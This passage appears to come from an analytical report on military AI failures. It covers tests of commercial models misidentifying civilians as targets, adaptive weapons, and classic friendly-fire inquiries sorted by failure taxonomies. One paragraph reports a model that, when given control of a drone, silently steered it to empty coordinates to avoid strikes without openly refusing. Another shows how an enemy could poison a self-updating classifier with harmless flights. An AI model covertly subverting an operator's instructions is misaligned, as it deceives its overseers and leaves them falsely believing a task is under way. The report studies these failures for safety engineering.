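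Vals did not test a weapon. Its experiments also left out legal checks, human oversight and the special versions of the models that companies supply to governments, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic replied that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in real operations, that its rules forbid such uses, and that it was already preparing more safeguards. The results also provide no evidence about the strike on Minab. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in that attack, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, and the Pentagon is still investigating.

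Jaff and Ozerov think that large models are still too slow to guide a drone in real time. They see a nearer risk that someone will use a large model to label huge amounts of combat video, and then train a small model for drones on the labels. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* also reports this risk. If the large model mistakes medics for soldiers, the small one will learn the same mistake. Johnson's list includes mislabeled data. Human labelers tend to make different mistakes from one another, but several drone makers who use the same large model would all end up with the same mistake.

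### Where the older categories run out

Marking an ambulance as a target fits the older schemes. Johnson would call it a faulty recommendation, and CNA's questions about protected persons and objects cover it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* claims that systems built around the most advanced models could also fail in ways that differ in kind from ordinary software defects. This claim is plausible for a few of the failures.

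The first difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no defined task. CNA asks whether a system can tell that an object is outside its training set, which makes sense for the gun because a developer can list what the training pictures show. Nobody outside the supplier can do that for a commercial language model, and the supplier would struggle. The US safety standard has a similar problem because its software index depends on what a function does. A chatbot has no safety impact when an officer uses it to tidy up a memo, but if the same officer asks it which of two vehicles to attack in the next minute, the index is 1, as it was for the destroyer's aid. An engineer can therefore apply the standard to each use, but not to the model. This is the best argument for approving models use by use, though such approval works only if something prevents the officer from typing in an unapproved question.

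Strength at one task can also hide a weakness at another. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (2026) tested small models that handle both text and images. Gemma3-12B earned a perfect score for tactical reasoning when it received the scene as text, but did badly when it had to find the targets in images itself. A person who reasons well about a battlefield can usually see it too, so an officer impressed by the model's written advice might not think to test whether it can find targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testers should therefore examine the model together with its data, displays, operators, chain of command and pace of work.

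Johnson lists a lack of explainability as a root cause and explainable output as a remedy. But a language model will nearly always give a reason when asked. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which these reasons matched users' expectations but did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. They also cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice. A program office could therefore implement Johnson's remedy with a feature that makes automation bias worse.

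Suppliers control some of the safeguards. A commercial model may refuse a request because of how its developers trained it, or a separate filter may block the request first. Users can seldom inspect either, and the supplier may set them differently for different customers. The Intercept (2026) describes a Pentagon contract that sought minimal refusals from OpenAI's technology but didn't specify for which kinds of request. A refusal can also be a failure, for example if a crew under attack needs an answer to a lawful question. If an army relies on several suppliers, one model may answer a question that another refuses. Researchers at Fudan University add that buying from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its rules, so the real limits come from the government's contracts and networks.

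OpenAI relies partly on a physical limit. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only from data centers, not on devices that could sit inside a weapon. This would help keep a model from steering a drone that has lost its radio link. It does not help in the case of the Chinese ship, because an analyst at a desk can still reach the model in the data center.

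In a version of Vals's second experiment in which the model could steer the drone, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon sent it only to empty coordinates, Albeu reports. Vals interpreted this as a way to avoid the strikes without openly refusing. No civilian would have died, and many people will prefer that outcome, but for a safety engineer it is still a serious failure because the crew would not know that the system had stopped doing what they asked. If the target had been a missile launcher aimed at their base, they would have believed that a drone was on its way. The nearest earlier entry is Colijn and Podar's "deceptive alignment", but that concerns a difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use. Tests of the gun's classifier would not cover this kind of failure, because the classifier has no information about what happens after it gives a label.

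Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers generative AI too inaccurate for targeting and says it is often right only about half the time. Probasco and colleagues, by contrast, see nothing inherently wrong with language models in decision support, as long as they are used only for tested tasks. A single accuracy figure for the whole technology is not very useful, since the error rate on one school ranged from zero to 69 percent. But the answers changed with the wording of the request, which supports Khlaaf's concern, because a buyer can restrict a model to certain tasks much more easily than to certain wordings.

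### Weapons that would keep learning

In *continual learning*, a model keeps updating itself from new data after deployment. Most AI systems do not do this. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by the researcher Ayeza Areej, warns about weapons that keep learning but gives no example of one in service. Areej cites two recent drone attacks in Ukraine, including one that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and says that neither involved a system adapting to battlefield data. Civilian software is moving in this direction. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a ByteDance benchmark on which newer AI agents improved at tasks after deployment much faster than older ones.

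Armies have a good reason to want systems that keep learning. In June 2026, Russian military vehicles appeared with vivid stripes meant to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explained that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images used to train the drone's classifier. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. A drone that learned from each encounter might adapt to the new paint in hours.

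A certificate no longer describes a weapon that has kept learning since it was tested, because testers certify a model with one particular set of parameters. If the gun's classifier passes its tests on Monday and updates itself on Tuesday, the results apply to a model that the gun no longer uses. The new model may be better on the whole, but, as with any retraining, it may have lost something the old one had learned, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A fixed model can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but the crew of a second gun with the same model can learn from the first gun's mistake. This is harder when the two guns have been learning at different bases, because they may no longer make the same mistakes.

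The gun also needs human feedback on whether it identified its targets correctly. If it shoots down an object and nobody examines the wreck, it may record a success even if the object wasn't hostile. If it learns from the operator's approvals, an operator who approves everything it labels hostile will reinforce its errors, and it will assign them higher confidence.

An enemy can supply lessons too. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what a weapon learns from. Suppose that the gun keeps an estimate p of the chance that an object of a certain shape is hostile. After each object, it moves the estimate a small fraction α of the way toward the outcome y, which is 1 for a hostile object and 0 for a harmless one:

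new p = (1 − α) × old p + α × y.

Suppose p starts at 0.9, α is 0.05, and the gun ignores any shape for which p is below 0.5. After n harmless flights in a row, p is 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 0.5 on the twelfth flight. An enemy could therefore send twelve unarmed drones past the base and then an armed one of the same shape, which the gun would ignore. Cruz and colleagues imagined the same trick with drone swarms, but their decision aid learned through monthly updates. A person preparing an update might notice twelve odd flights, but no one prepares the updates when a gun updates itself.

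Limits on updates help somewhat. With α at 0.01, the enemy would need 59 flights. The developers could also forbid p to move more than 0.1 from its certified value, in which case no number of flights would bring it below 0.8. But the same limit would stop the gun from learning that the survey drone, which really is harmless, is harmless. The software cannot tell an honest change in the traffic from a staged one, because both look like a run of harmless flights. (The formula is far simpler than a real classifier, and the figures are invented.)

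It is safer to separate collecting data from learning. The gun would record sensor data, developers would train a new version elsewhere, and testers would approve that version before it was installed on any gun. Each version would not change during use, and the crew could return to the previous one if something went wrong. This would be slower than learning on the spot, but a week's delay may be tolerable against striped paint. Areej wants firm limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, constant monitoring, and a reliable way to switch them off or reassess them when their behavior changes. The diplomats' draft of December 2025 took a similar position.

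Frequent retesting makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. In a test like the one suggested for the destroyer's aid, with 300 simulated attacks and no misses allowed, a version that misses 1 percent of attacks has about a 5 percent chance of passing. That risk is acceptable for one test, but if the developers keep submitting new versions that are no better, the chance that at least one will pass reaches about 50 percent by the fourteenth test. Officials should therefore see how many earlier versions failed, and demand a longer test if many did.

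Militaries that use commercial models already face a version of this problem, even if the models do not learn in use, because suppliers replace them every few months. In the Vals tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6 percent of trials with satellite images, and Opus 5.5 marked one in 92 percent. (Some of those targets may have been legitimate, since the images showed a military compound.) Vals attributes the rise to a January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The timing fits, but much else changed between the two models. A unit that had tested the older model and expected the newer one to be as cautious would have been wrong. A buyer can require by contract that the supplier keep the tested version available, and can repeat its own tests before accepting the next version.

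## Sorting real accidents and incidents

The counter-drone gun is invented, so the causes of its accidents could be chosen to suit the example. Real accidents are harder to sort because records have gaps, witnesses misremember, and governments would prefer a particular answer. Military investigators closely examined two such cases, one in 1988 when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and one in 2003 when a US missile battery shot down a British jet. There is much less evidence about two recent events, a US Navy boat test in 2025 and a drone strike in Ukraine in 2026.

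### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

In the summer of 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. One of its cruisers, the USS *Vincennes*, carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays that can track many aircraft and ships at once. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes, logs and crew testimony to reconstruct, almost second by second, how the cruiser shot down the airliner by accident.

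On the morning of July 3, the *Vincennes* and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Aegis picked it up at 47 nautical miles. A crew member labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every aircraft coming out of Iran.

Military forces identify aircraft with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a radio query prompts the aircraft's transponder to answer with a code. The airliner was answering with a civilian code. But one operator's console briefly displayed a different code, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14. The investigators could not prove where this code came from. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and it stayed aimed there unless someone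 adjusted it by hand, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground after the airliner had left.

One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. The captain, Will Rogers, had planned to fire at 20 miles, but waited because the aircraft was giving off none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. Rogers's adviser on air defense passed the report on without looking at the same figures, which were in front of him. Rogers turned the firing key seven minutes after takeoff. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people aboard.

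Aegis had recorded accurate data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, consulted a Navy medical team about the reports of a descent. The team pointed to fatigue, stress and what it called "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are convinced of what is happening may reject data that don't fit. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, also cited how Rogers had organized his crew. Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer had taken over that officer's usual post, which removed a second check on incoming reports.

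The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. He emphasized problems that Rogers could not control, such as the gun battle, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time, and he held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a fight. (The inquiry also found that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters during the battle.)

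The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude, so Crowe recommended adding an indicator of whether a contact was ascending or descending, and further design work to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted officers to confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the captain fires. Crist proposed tests of how crews cope with peak stress, and said he would correct the order that labeled everything from Iran as a presumed enemy. The defense secretary approved the inquiry's recommendations with Crist's and Crowe's changes.

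### The Patriot and two friendly jets

Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Late on March 22, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery began to track a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait. The crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

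The crew had followed its rules of engagement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement did too little to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had taken for such a missile.
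- Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a nearby battery and saw less of the air traffic.
- The battery did not have the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used.
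- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about.
- The route back to base took no account of where the Patriots stood and where their missiles could reach.
- Aircrews had misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

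The British board and FlightGlobal (2004) both describe the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that its crew was working apart from its headquarters. People decided to launch, as they did on the *Vincennes*, so both engagements were semi-autonomous in the directive's sense.

The British recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, and closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who flew in it. The head of RAF Strike Command added that a controller should check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and that the cockpit should show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army controlled the broad criteria, the rules and the training, and the British could not instruct it to change them. On those matters, the published recommendations were for British liaison officers to follow up on whatever the Americans did.

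On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot had again classified a friendly jet as a missile, this time a ballistic one. According to FlightGlobal, the British ministry called the circumstances of the Tornado's loss "unique", and some of them were, but both losses involved this misclassification.

Neither Aegis nor Patriot used machine learning. Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria, and Aegis, as Crowe pointed out, was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. The accidents are still relevant to trained models because both crews had to act within minutes on a label that was hard to check. A trained classifier would not have given Patriot's crew more time, and it would have made the inquiry harder. The British board could establish what the criteria covered and conclude that they were too broad, whereas investigators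 of a trained model would have to infer from tests how broad its criteria were.

### Boats that stopped

In May 2025, Navy personnel off California tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen failed, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025), as relayed by Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reports that the boats rejected their inputs, idled automatically and lay dead in the water, and that crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, but the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

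Anduril responded to that autumn's reports about several of its products with an essay, titled "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built" according to Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*. The essay contained the phrase in the Journal's headline and described failures as "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). A company spokeswoman also called some failures "isolated examples", but she was talking about crashes of Anduril's Altius drones that Reuters had reported, not about the boats.

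Failures are normal in development, but that does not help classify this one. "Rejected their inputs" describes a failure mode that could have several causes. An operator may have sent a wrong command, a programmer may have made the software reject a correct one, or the command may have arrived damaged.

The boats probably stopped for the same reason. If each boat had an independent 1 percent chance of stopping, the chance that more than a dozen out of 30 would stop in the same test would be practically zero. The boats ran the same software and probably received similar commands, so one fault could stop many of them. Sending 30 boats in case a few fail does not protect a commander against such a fault.

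In a separate incident that summer, two dozen Navy drone boats drifted for nearly an hour after the satellite internet service Starlink went down, as Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* reports. This incident was easier to sort because it exactly fits the directive's entry for degraded communications, although the two incidents would have looked much the same from a nearby ship.

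### The drone at the gas station

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone dived toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, struck a building beside it and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarizes the New York Times article that brought the case to wide attention on August 24. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined wreckage believe software chose the target.

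The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays the investigators' account that operators sent the drone toward a specific gas station and the drone picked out an object during the last part of its flight. It was probably aiming for propane tanks but could not get around the building. The investigators found no antennas for remote control, but they found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer, which held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code for recognizing certain kinds of objects.

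The missing antennas alone prove little, because a drone can also fly a preprogrammed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is better evidence, but accounts differ about where it came from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) says it was in the wreckage of this strike, while The Insider refers to modules from other Russian drones. If the code came from a similar drone, investigators must still infer what this one did from what that model can do.

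Some reports dropped this uncertainty as the story spread. Rzeczpospolita quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, as saying that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider reports her view without that condition, and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the theory as confirmed.

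Even if the investigators are right, the weapon may not have been autonomous in the directive's sense. If the operators selected the gas station, the software may only have chosen which part of it to hit, and the weapon would arguably be semi-autonomous. If they sent the drone to a general area, as International Business Times reports, and let it attack anything on its list, it was autonomous. Examining the code cannot resolve this, because the answer depends on what the operators had in mind at launch.

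### Four events, three schemes

The table sorts the four events by the causes of failure in the US directive, by Johnson's root causes and by the classes that Puscas drew up for UNIDIR. Johnson and Puscas wrote about AI systems, so their categories apply to the two older accidents only by analogy.

| Event | Directive's causes | Johnson's root causes | UNIDIR's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Human error; faulty interaction between people and machines | Operator error; erroneous operational data; overwhelming complexity | Human-machine interaction; miscalculation |
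| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Malfunction; degraded communications; human error; faulty interaction between people and machines | Weak validation; prediction error; uncertain operational data; trust issues | Safety; human-machine interaction |
| Navy boats, 2025 | Coding error, degraded communications or human error | Corrupted operational data, operator error or none | Safety, unless somebody tampered with the boats |
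| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 | None for the choice of target; unanticipated situation for the building in its way | None for the choice of target; incomplete data for the building | Proliferation |

Some of these classifications are a poor fit. On the *Vincennes*, an operator appears to have matched one aircraft's code with another aircraft's track. Johnson's root cause "mislabeled or misassociated data" describes this error, but she lists it among problems that arise in training data, before deployment. The closest root cause for operations is erroneous data, although the data may all have been correct and only the match wrong.

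Patriot's broad criteria are also hard to classify. The closest of Johnson's entries is "weak validation", because a test against friendly aircraft with failed transponders could have exposed the problem. It was not a coding error, since the software apparently did what its programmers intended, and nothing had malfunctioned.

### One accident under several headings

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command named a single technical cause for the loss of the Tornado, the failed transponder, which led Patriot to misidentify the jet. Its investigators also concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. Anyone relying only on that account would classify the accident as a "malfunction". But Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the UK findings to Parliament, said that no single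 cause was to blame.

The British version is the more useful one, because several of the factors had to coincide. A calculation with invented figures shows what follows from this. Say that friendly aircraft fly past a battery 2,000 times during a war. On one flight in 500 the transponder has failed without anyone noticing, and half of these silent aircraft match the criteria for a missile. The crew then sees

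2,000 × 1/500 × 1/2 = 2

false missile symbols. If the crew fires half the time before the computer corrects itself, the battery shoots down one friendly aircraft on average.

Halving any of the three fractions halves the expected losses. The army could do this with more reliable transponders, narrower criteria or a slightly longer wait, so it is more useful to ask which of these is easiest to change than which was the real cause. The crew also needed training on false alarms. By these figures, if the enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile at this battery during the war, two of the three missile symbols the crew sees will be friendly aircraft.

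A scheme that allows one heading per accident would discard all of this. But if analysts record every factor, a thorough inquiry will produce more entries than a short one, and that alone will make the accident look more complicated in the statistics. The British inquiry was thorough but slow. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes much of the delay to a study of the Tornado's IFF and to the difficulty of getting American technical data in a format British systems could use.

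### The system or the crew

The first official account of the *Vincennes* accident would have put it in the wrong category. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first described the aircraft as diving, flying at the speed of a warplane and outside the normal air corridor. An analyst sorting the case that week might have concluded that an airliner had behaved like an attacker, and chosen "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Fogarty later found that it had been climbing within its corridor.

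Time reported that Navy leaders feared for weeks that the accident would discredit Aegis, until leaks from Fogarty's inquiry shifted the blame from the system to the sailors who had misread its data. The Pentagon's final position was milder, faulting one officer for not verifying what he told the captain but clearing Rogers and his crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

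Some evidence supports blaming the crew of the *Vincennes*. Another American ship, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same airliner and judged it non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, as Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes. The available information was therefore good enough to reach the right answer. However, the *Sides* was about 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats, so its crew had an easier job.

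There is also evidence against the design, some of it from Crowe. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, then recommended changing the design so that a captain would not have to shift attention between displays. He can be right on both points, because the system showed the correct altitude, but on small readouts that neither Rogers nor his adviser consulted, and the large screens left it out. Operator and design also both contributed to the code that started the F-14 report, since an operator did not move the query, and the console required moving it by hand.

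The facts fit either "operator error" or "faulty interaction between people and machines". Classifying the case as operator error leads to retraining a petty officer, while the other category leads to an engineer examining the large screens, which every Aegis crew used. An analyst who has to choose should probably prefer faulty interaction, because the next crew will have different people but the same displays. Johnson's list is less helpful here than the directive, because it has no entry for a confusing display and "operator error" is its easiest entry to apply.

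Records can narrow the disagreement. The ship's tapes showed the aircraft's true altitude and what many of the operators had done at their consoles. But the investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had done at their own consoles, and they needed this to judge how far the display had misled the two.

### A stop that may have been safe

Idling may have been the correct behaviour. It could count as safe fail, one of Johnson's four strategies, because it is a sensible response to a command that a boat cannot interpret. Otherwise, 30 boats might have acted on an uncertain interpretation. Under the directive, it was still a failure because the boats lost their intended function. Under UNIDIR's 2016 definition, it was not an accident because nobody was harmed.

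Whether stopping is safe depends on what is nearby. In another Navy test off California in 2025, a drone boat stalled, and a second one hit its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries Reuters' reporting on both accidents, quotes a source who blamed software failures combined with human error. The two accidents show that the idling and the overnight towing in May were both risky, and that the sailors' warning deserved attention even though nobody was hurt then.

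Labels that describe only the harm would miss this. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI to assign its labels, classifies the company's drone failures as economic or property harm and lists object recognition among the tasks involved. Neither label would be much use for the boats, because the main risk was to people and a boat that rejects a command may have recognized every object around it correctly.

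### When "failure" is the wrong word

The Zaporizhzhia strike raises a different problem, because the drone may have done roughly what its users wanted. According to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, the drone's developers had trained it to recognize civilian targets, including fuel tanks. Rzeczpospolita adds that, according to local authorities, other drones of this kind had also been aimed at gas stations and propane tanks. If so, the attack on the gas station was intentional, and the only failure from the users' point of view was that the drone hit a wall.

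Under a literal reading of the directive, this was still a failure. The drone used force against a building that its operators presumably had not chosen, which counts as an unintended engagement. An engineer could trace this to poor obstacle avoidance. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert quoted by Rzeczpospolita, thinks the developers had trained the system in virtual reality, so its training may not have included a building in that position. The engineer would recommend more varied training scenes. That would be sound safety engineering, but it would also help the next drone reach the propane, where an explosion could kill more people than the one at the wall did.

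The directive and Johnson's taxonomy both measure failure against the user's intentions, so neither covers harm that the user wanted or was willing to cause. This is a reasonable limit for a safety taxonomy, but analysts should establish what the users intended before they start sorting. If the users meant to attack a gas station, analysts should leave the case out of their failure statistics. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* makes the related argument that the gravest danger from these weapons is that governments will deliberately use them against civilians.

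Puscas's scheme does have a place for the strike, because its proliferation class covers the spread of autonomous weapons. The hardware, Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers, although Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia.

### The remedies, and who could have known

Each scheme would have led to different remedies. Puscas proposes none, so the UNIDIR column lists measures one might naturally consider given her classes.

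| Event | Directive | Johnson | UNIDIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Realistic tests with airliners in the air during a battle | An alert when a spoken report contradicts the recorded data | A direct line between warships and civilian air controllers |
| Patriot and Tornado | Tests of the criteria on friendly aircraft that do not answer IFF | Criteria that fit Iraq's missiles; a short delay before firing | Training in when to doubt the label |
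| Navy boats | Tests of the whole fleet's response to bad commands | Keep the automatic stop; plan how to recover the boats | Nothing specific |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Nothing that would protect the victims | Nothing that would protect the victims | Controls on parts; agreed limits on targets |

Someone could have known enough to apply most of these measures. Investigators had already found the same type of module in other Russian drones before the Zaporizhzhia strike, but knowing this would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because Nvidia says it cannot track its modules once resellers have them. Nobody can judge whether the fault in the boats was foreseeable without knowing what it was, but the danger of a dozen motionless boats among other vessels was obvious in advance.

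The designers of the large screens on the *Vincennes* knew that the screens did not show altitude. The Navy also knew that airliners used Bandar Abbas and flew over the area where it was fighting. A drill in which one late airliner took off during a mock battle might have shown how little the crew would check. Planners could have expected somebody under that much pressure to misread something, though nobody could have predicted that a particular petty officer would report a descent while his console showed a climb. A month after the accident, Crist proposed testing crews under peak stress.

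Nearly all the relevant information about the Tornado accident was also available beforehand. The army could have compared the criteria with Iraq's weapons, and it knew that the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. The exception was the transponder fault. Ground crew had found the transponder working before the engines started, and investigators realized only after the accident that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. An engineer listing failure modes would probably have missed this one. The RAF added a check after takeoff to its recommendations. A controller queries the aircraft, and if it does not reply, the crew learns that something is wrong, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

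## Do taxonomies help engineers prevent failures?

A list of failure modes can miss an important fault, and would probably have missed the one in the Tornado's transponder. Some safety researchers think this is typical, and argue that engineers who list what can break will overlook many serious accidents. They think engineers should instead study how people and machines control a system. A program office can pay for only so many weeks of analysis, so it has to decide how many to spend on lists.

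### What a list does for an engineer

Taxonomies can help engineers anticipate failures they have not seen themselves. The engineers who designed the counter-drone gun knew about lenses, motors and software, but perhaps none of them had seen a classifier give a confident label to something missing from its training pictures. Other people had seen this happen and written it down. Reading "missing rare examples" on Johnson's list takes a second and could prompt the engineers to ask for pictures of damaged drones before training starts, when they are easy to add.

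*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports on 11 interviews about how teams look for hazards in AI products. Teams usually begin by brainstorming with people from several disciplines. The paper identifies opportunities for better knowledge of what had gone wrong with similar products, incident databases that are easier to search, and better communication between technical and non-technical staff. A good taxonomy would help with each of these. The interviews also revealed obstacles, including a lack of tools, pressure to release products quickly, and safety procedures that do not fit modern software development. Because the study relies on interviews about what engineers do and want, it cannot show whether the improvements would prevent accidents.

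Shared definitions also prevent misunderstandings. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) complains that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended. Safety engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people, property or the environment. If the gun's developer calls the classifier "safe" because it met its accuracy target, the officer in charge of the airfield may think the gun won't fire on helicopters.

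A taxonomy can also link remedies to phases of work, as Cruz and colleagues' schedule did. Their schedule would work just as well with more specific remedies.

### Learning from other people's accidents

Engineers can learn from accidents elsewhere if someone has classified them. By October 2025, the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection based on press reports, held more than 1,200 cases in which AI systems had caused harm or nearly done so. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, derived six mechanisms from a close study of more than 200 of these cases, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The examples below are invented.

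| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example at the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | The gun destroys a hostile drone |
| AI misuse | A user does harm that the developers did not intend | A crew member shoots down a neighbor's hobby drone out of spite |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | A hacker makes the gun ignore hostile drones |
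| AI failure | The AI makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | In automatic mode, the gun fires on the survey drone |
| Failure of human oversight | A person and a machine fail as a team | The operator approves the shot at the survey drone |
| Integration harm | The system does unintended harm because of where or how people use it | Wreckage from a hostile drone lands on a village |

Each mechanism needs its own remedies. Performance standards and testing, for example, can reduce AI failures but do little about an operator who approves everything. Hoffmann puts autonomous weapons under harm by design, since they do harm even when they work properly. Hoffmann also notes that systems designed for harm can fail and do harm that nobody intended, so an analyst can use a second category for the survey drone instead of putting every accident with the gun in one.

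Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, because many incidents involved AI systems built for a single purpose. The gun's classifier is such a system, and a rule that covered only the most powerful models would not apply to it. But the database reflects what journalists choose to report, so it overrepresents events that attract attention and is unlikely to include accidents that armed forces keep secret.

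In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor describe Goals, Methods and Failures, another scheme for the same database. Annotators label what each system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the failure. In one incident, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him by mistake. The goal was obviously translation, and news reports mentioned that Facebook used neural networks. Annotators inferred the causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data", from earlier translation incidents and expert knowledge of such software.

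Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. Experts had labeled about 12 percent of the database when Pittaras and McGregor described the scheme, and only about half of the labels were "known".

The gun's developers could use the scheme as an index to past incidents. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists 74 incidents in which the system almost certainly used object-detection software, and 68 in which one cause was almost certainly "generalization failure", meaning that a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data. The developers could read a few of these cases before collecting pictures.

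The counts are less reliable than the individual cases, because annotators see how others labeled similar incidents before choosing their own labels. This is sensible when a news report contains few technical details, but it allows an early guess to spread. If the first annotator of a translation incident blamed limited training data, later annotators may do the same, and the total will partly measure how often they copied the first annotator.

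Pittaras and McGregor interpret strong disagreement between annotators as a sign that the system is opaque. It could also mean that the labels are badly defined, as "biased" and "skewed" are on the Navy study's poster. To test this, several analysts could separately sort accidents that had thorough public inquiries, such as the loss of the Tornado. If they still disagreed, the labels would more likely be the problem.

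Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two analysts sort 100 accidents into "data" and "operator" and agree on 80. If each of them puts 80 accidents under "data", they would agree on about

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent

by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible, which here gives

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

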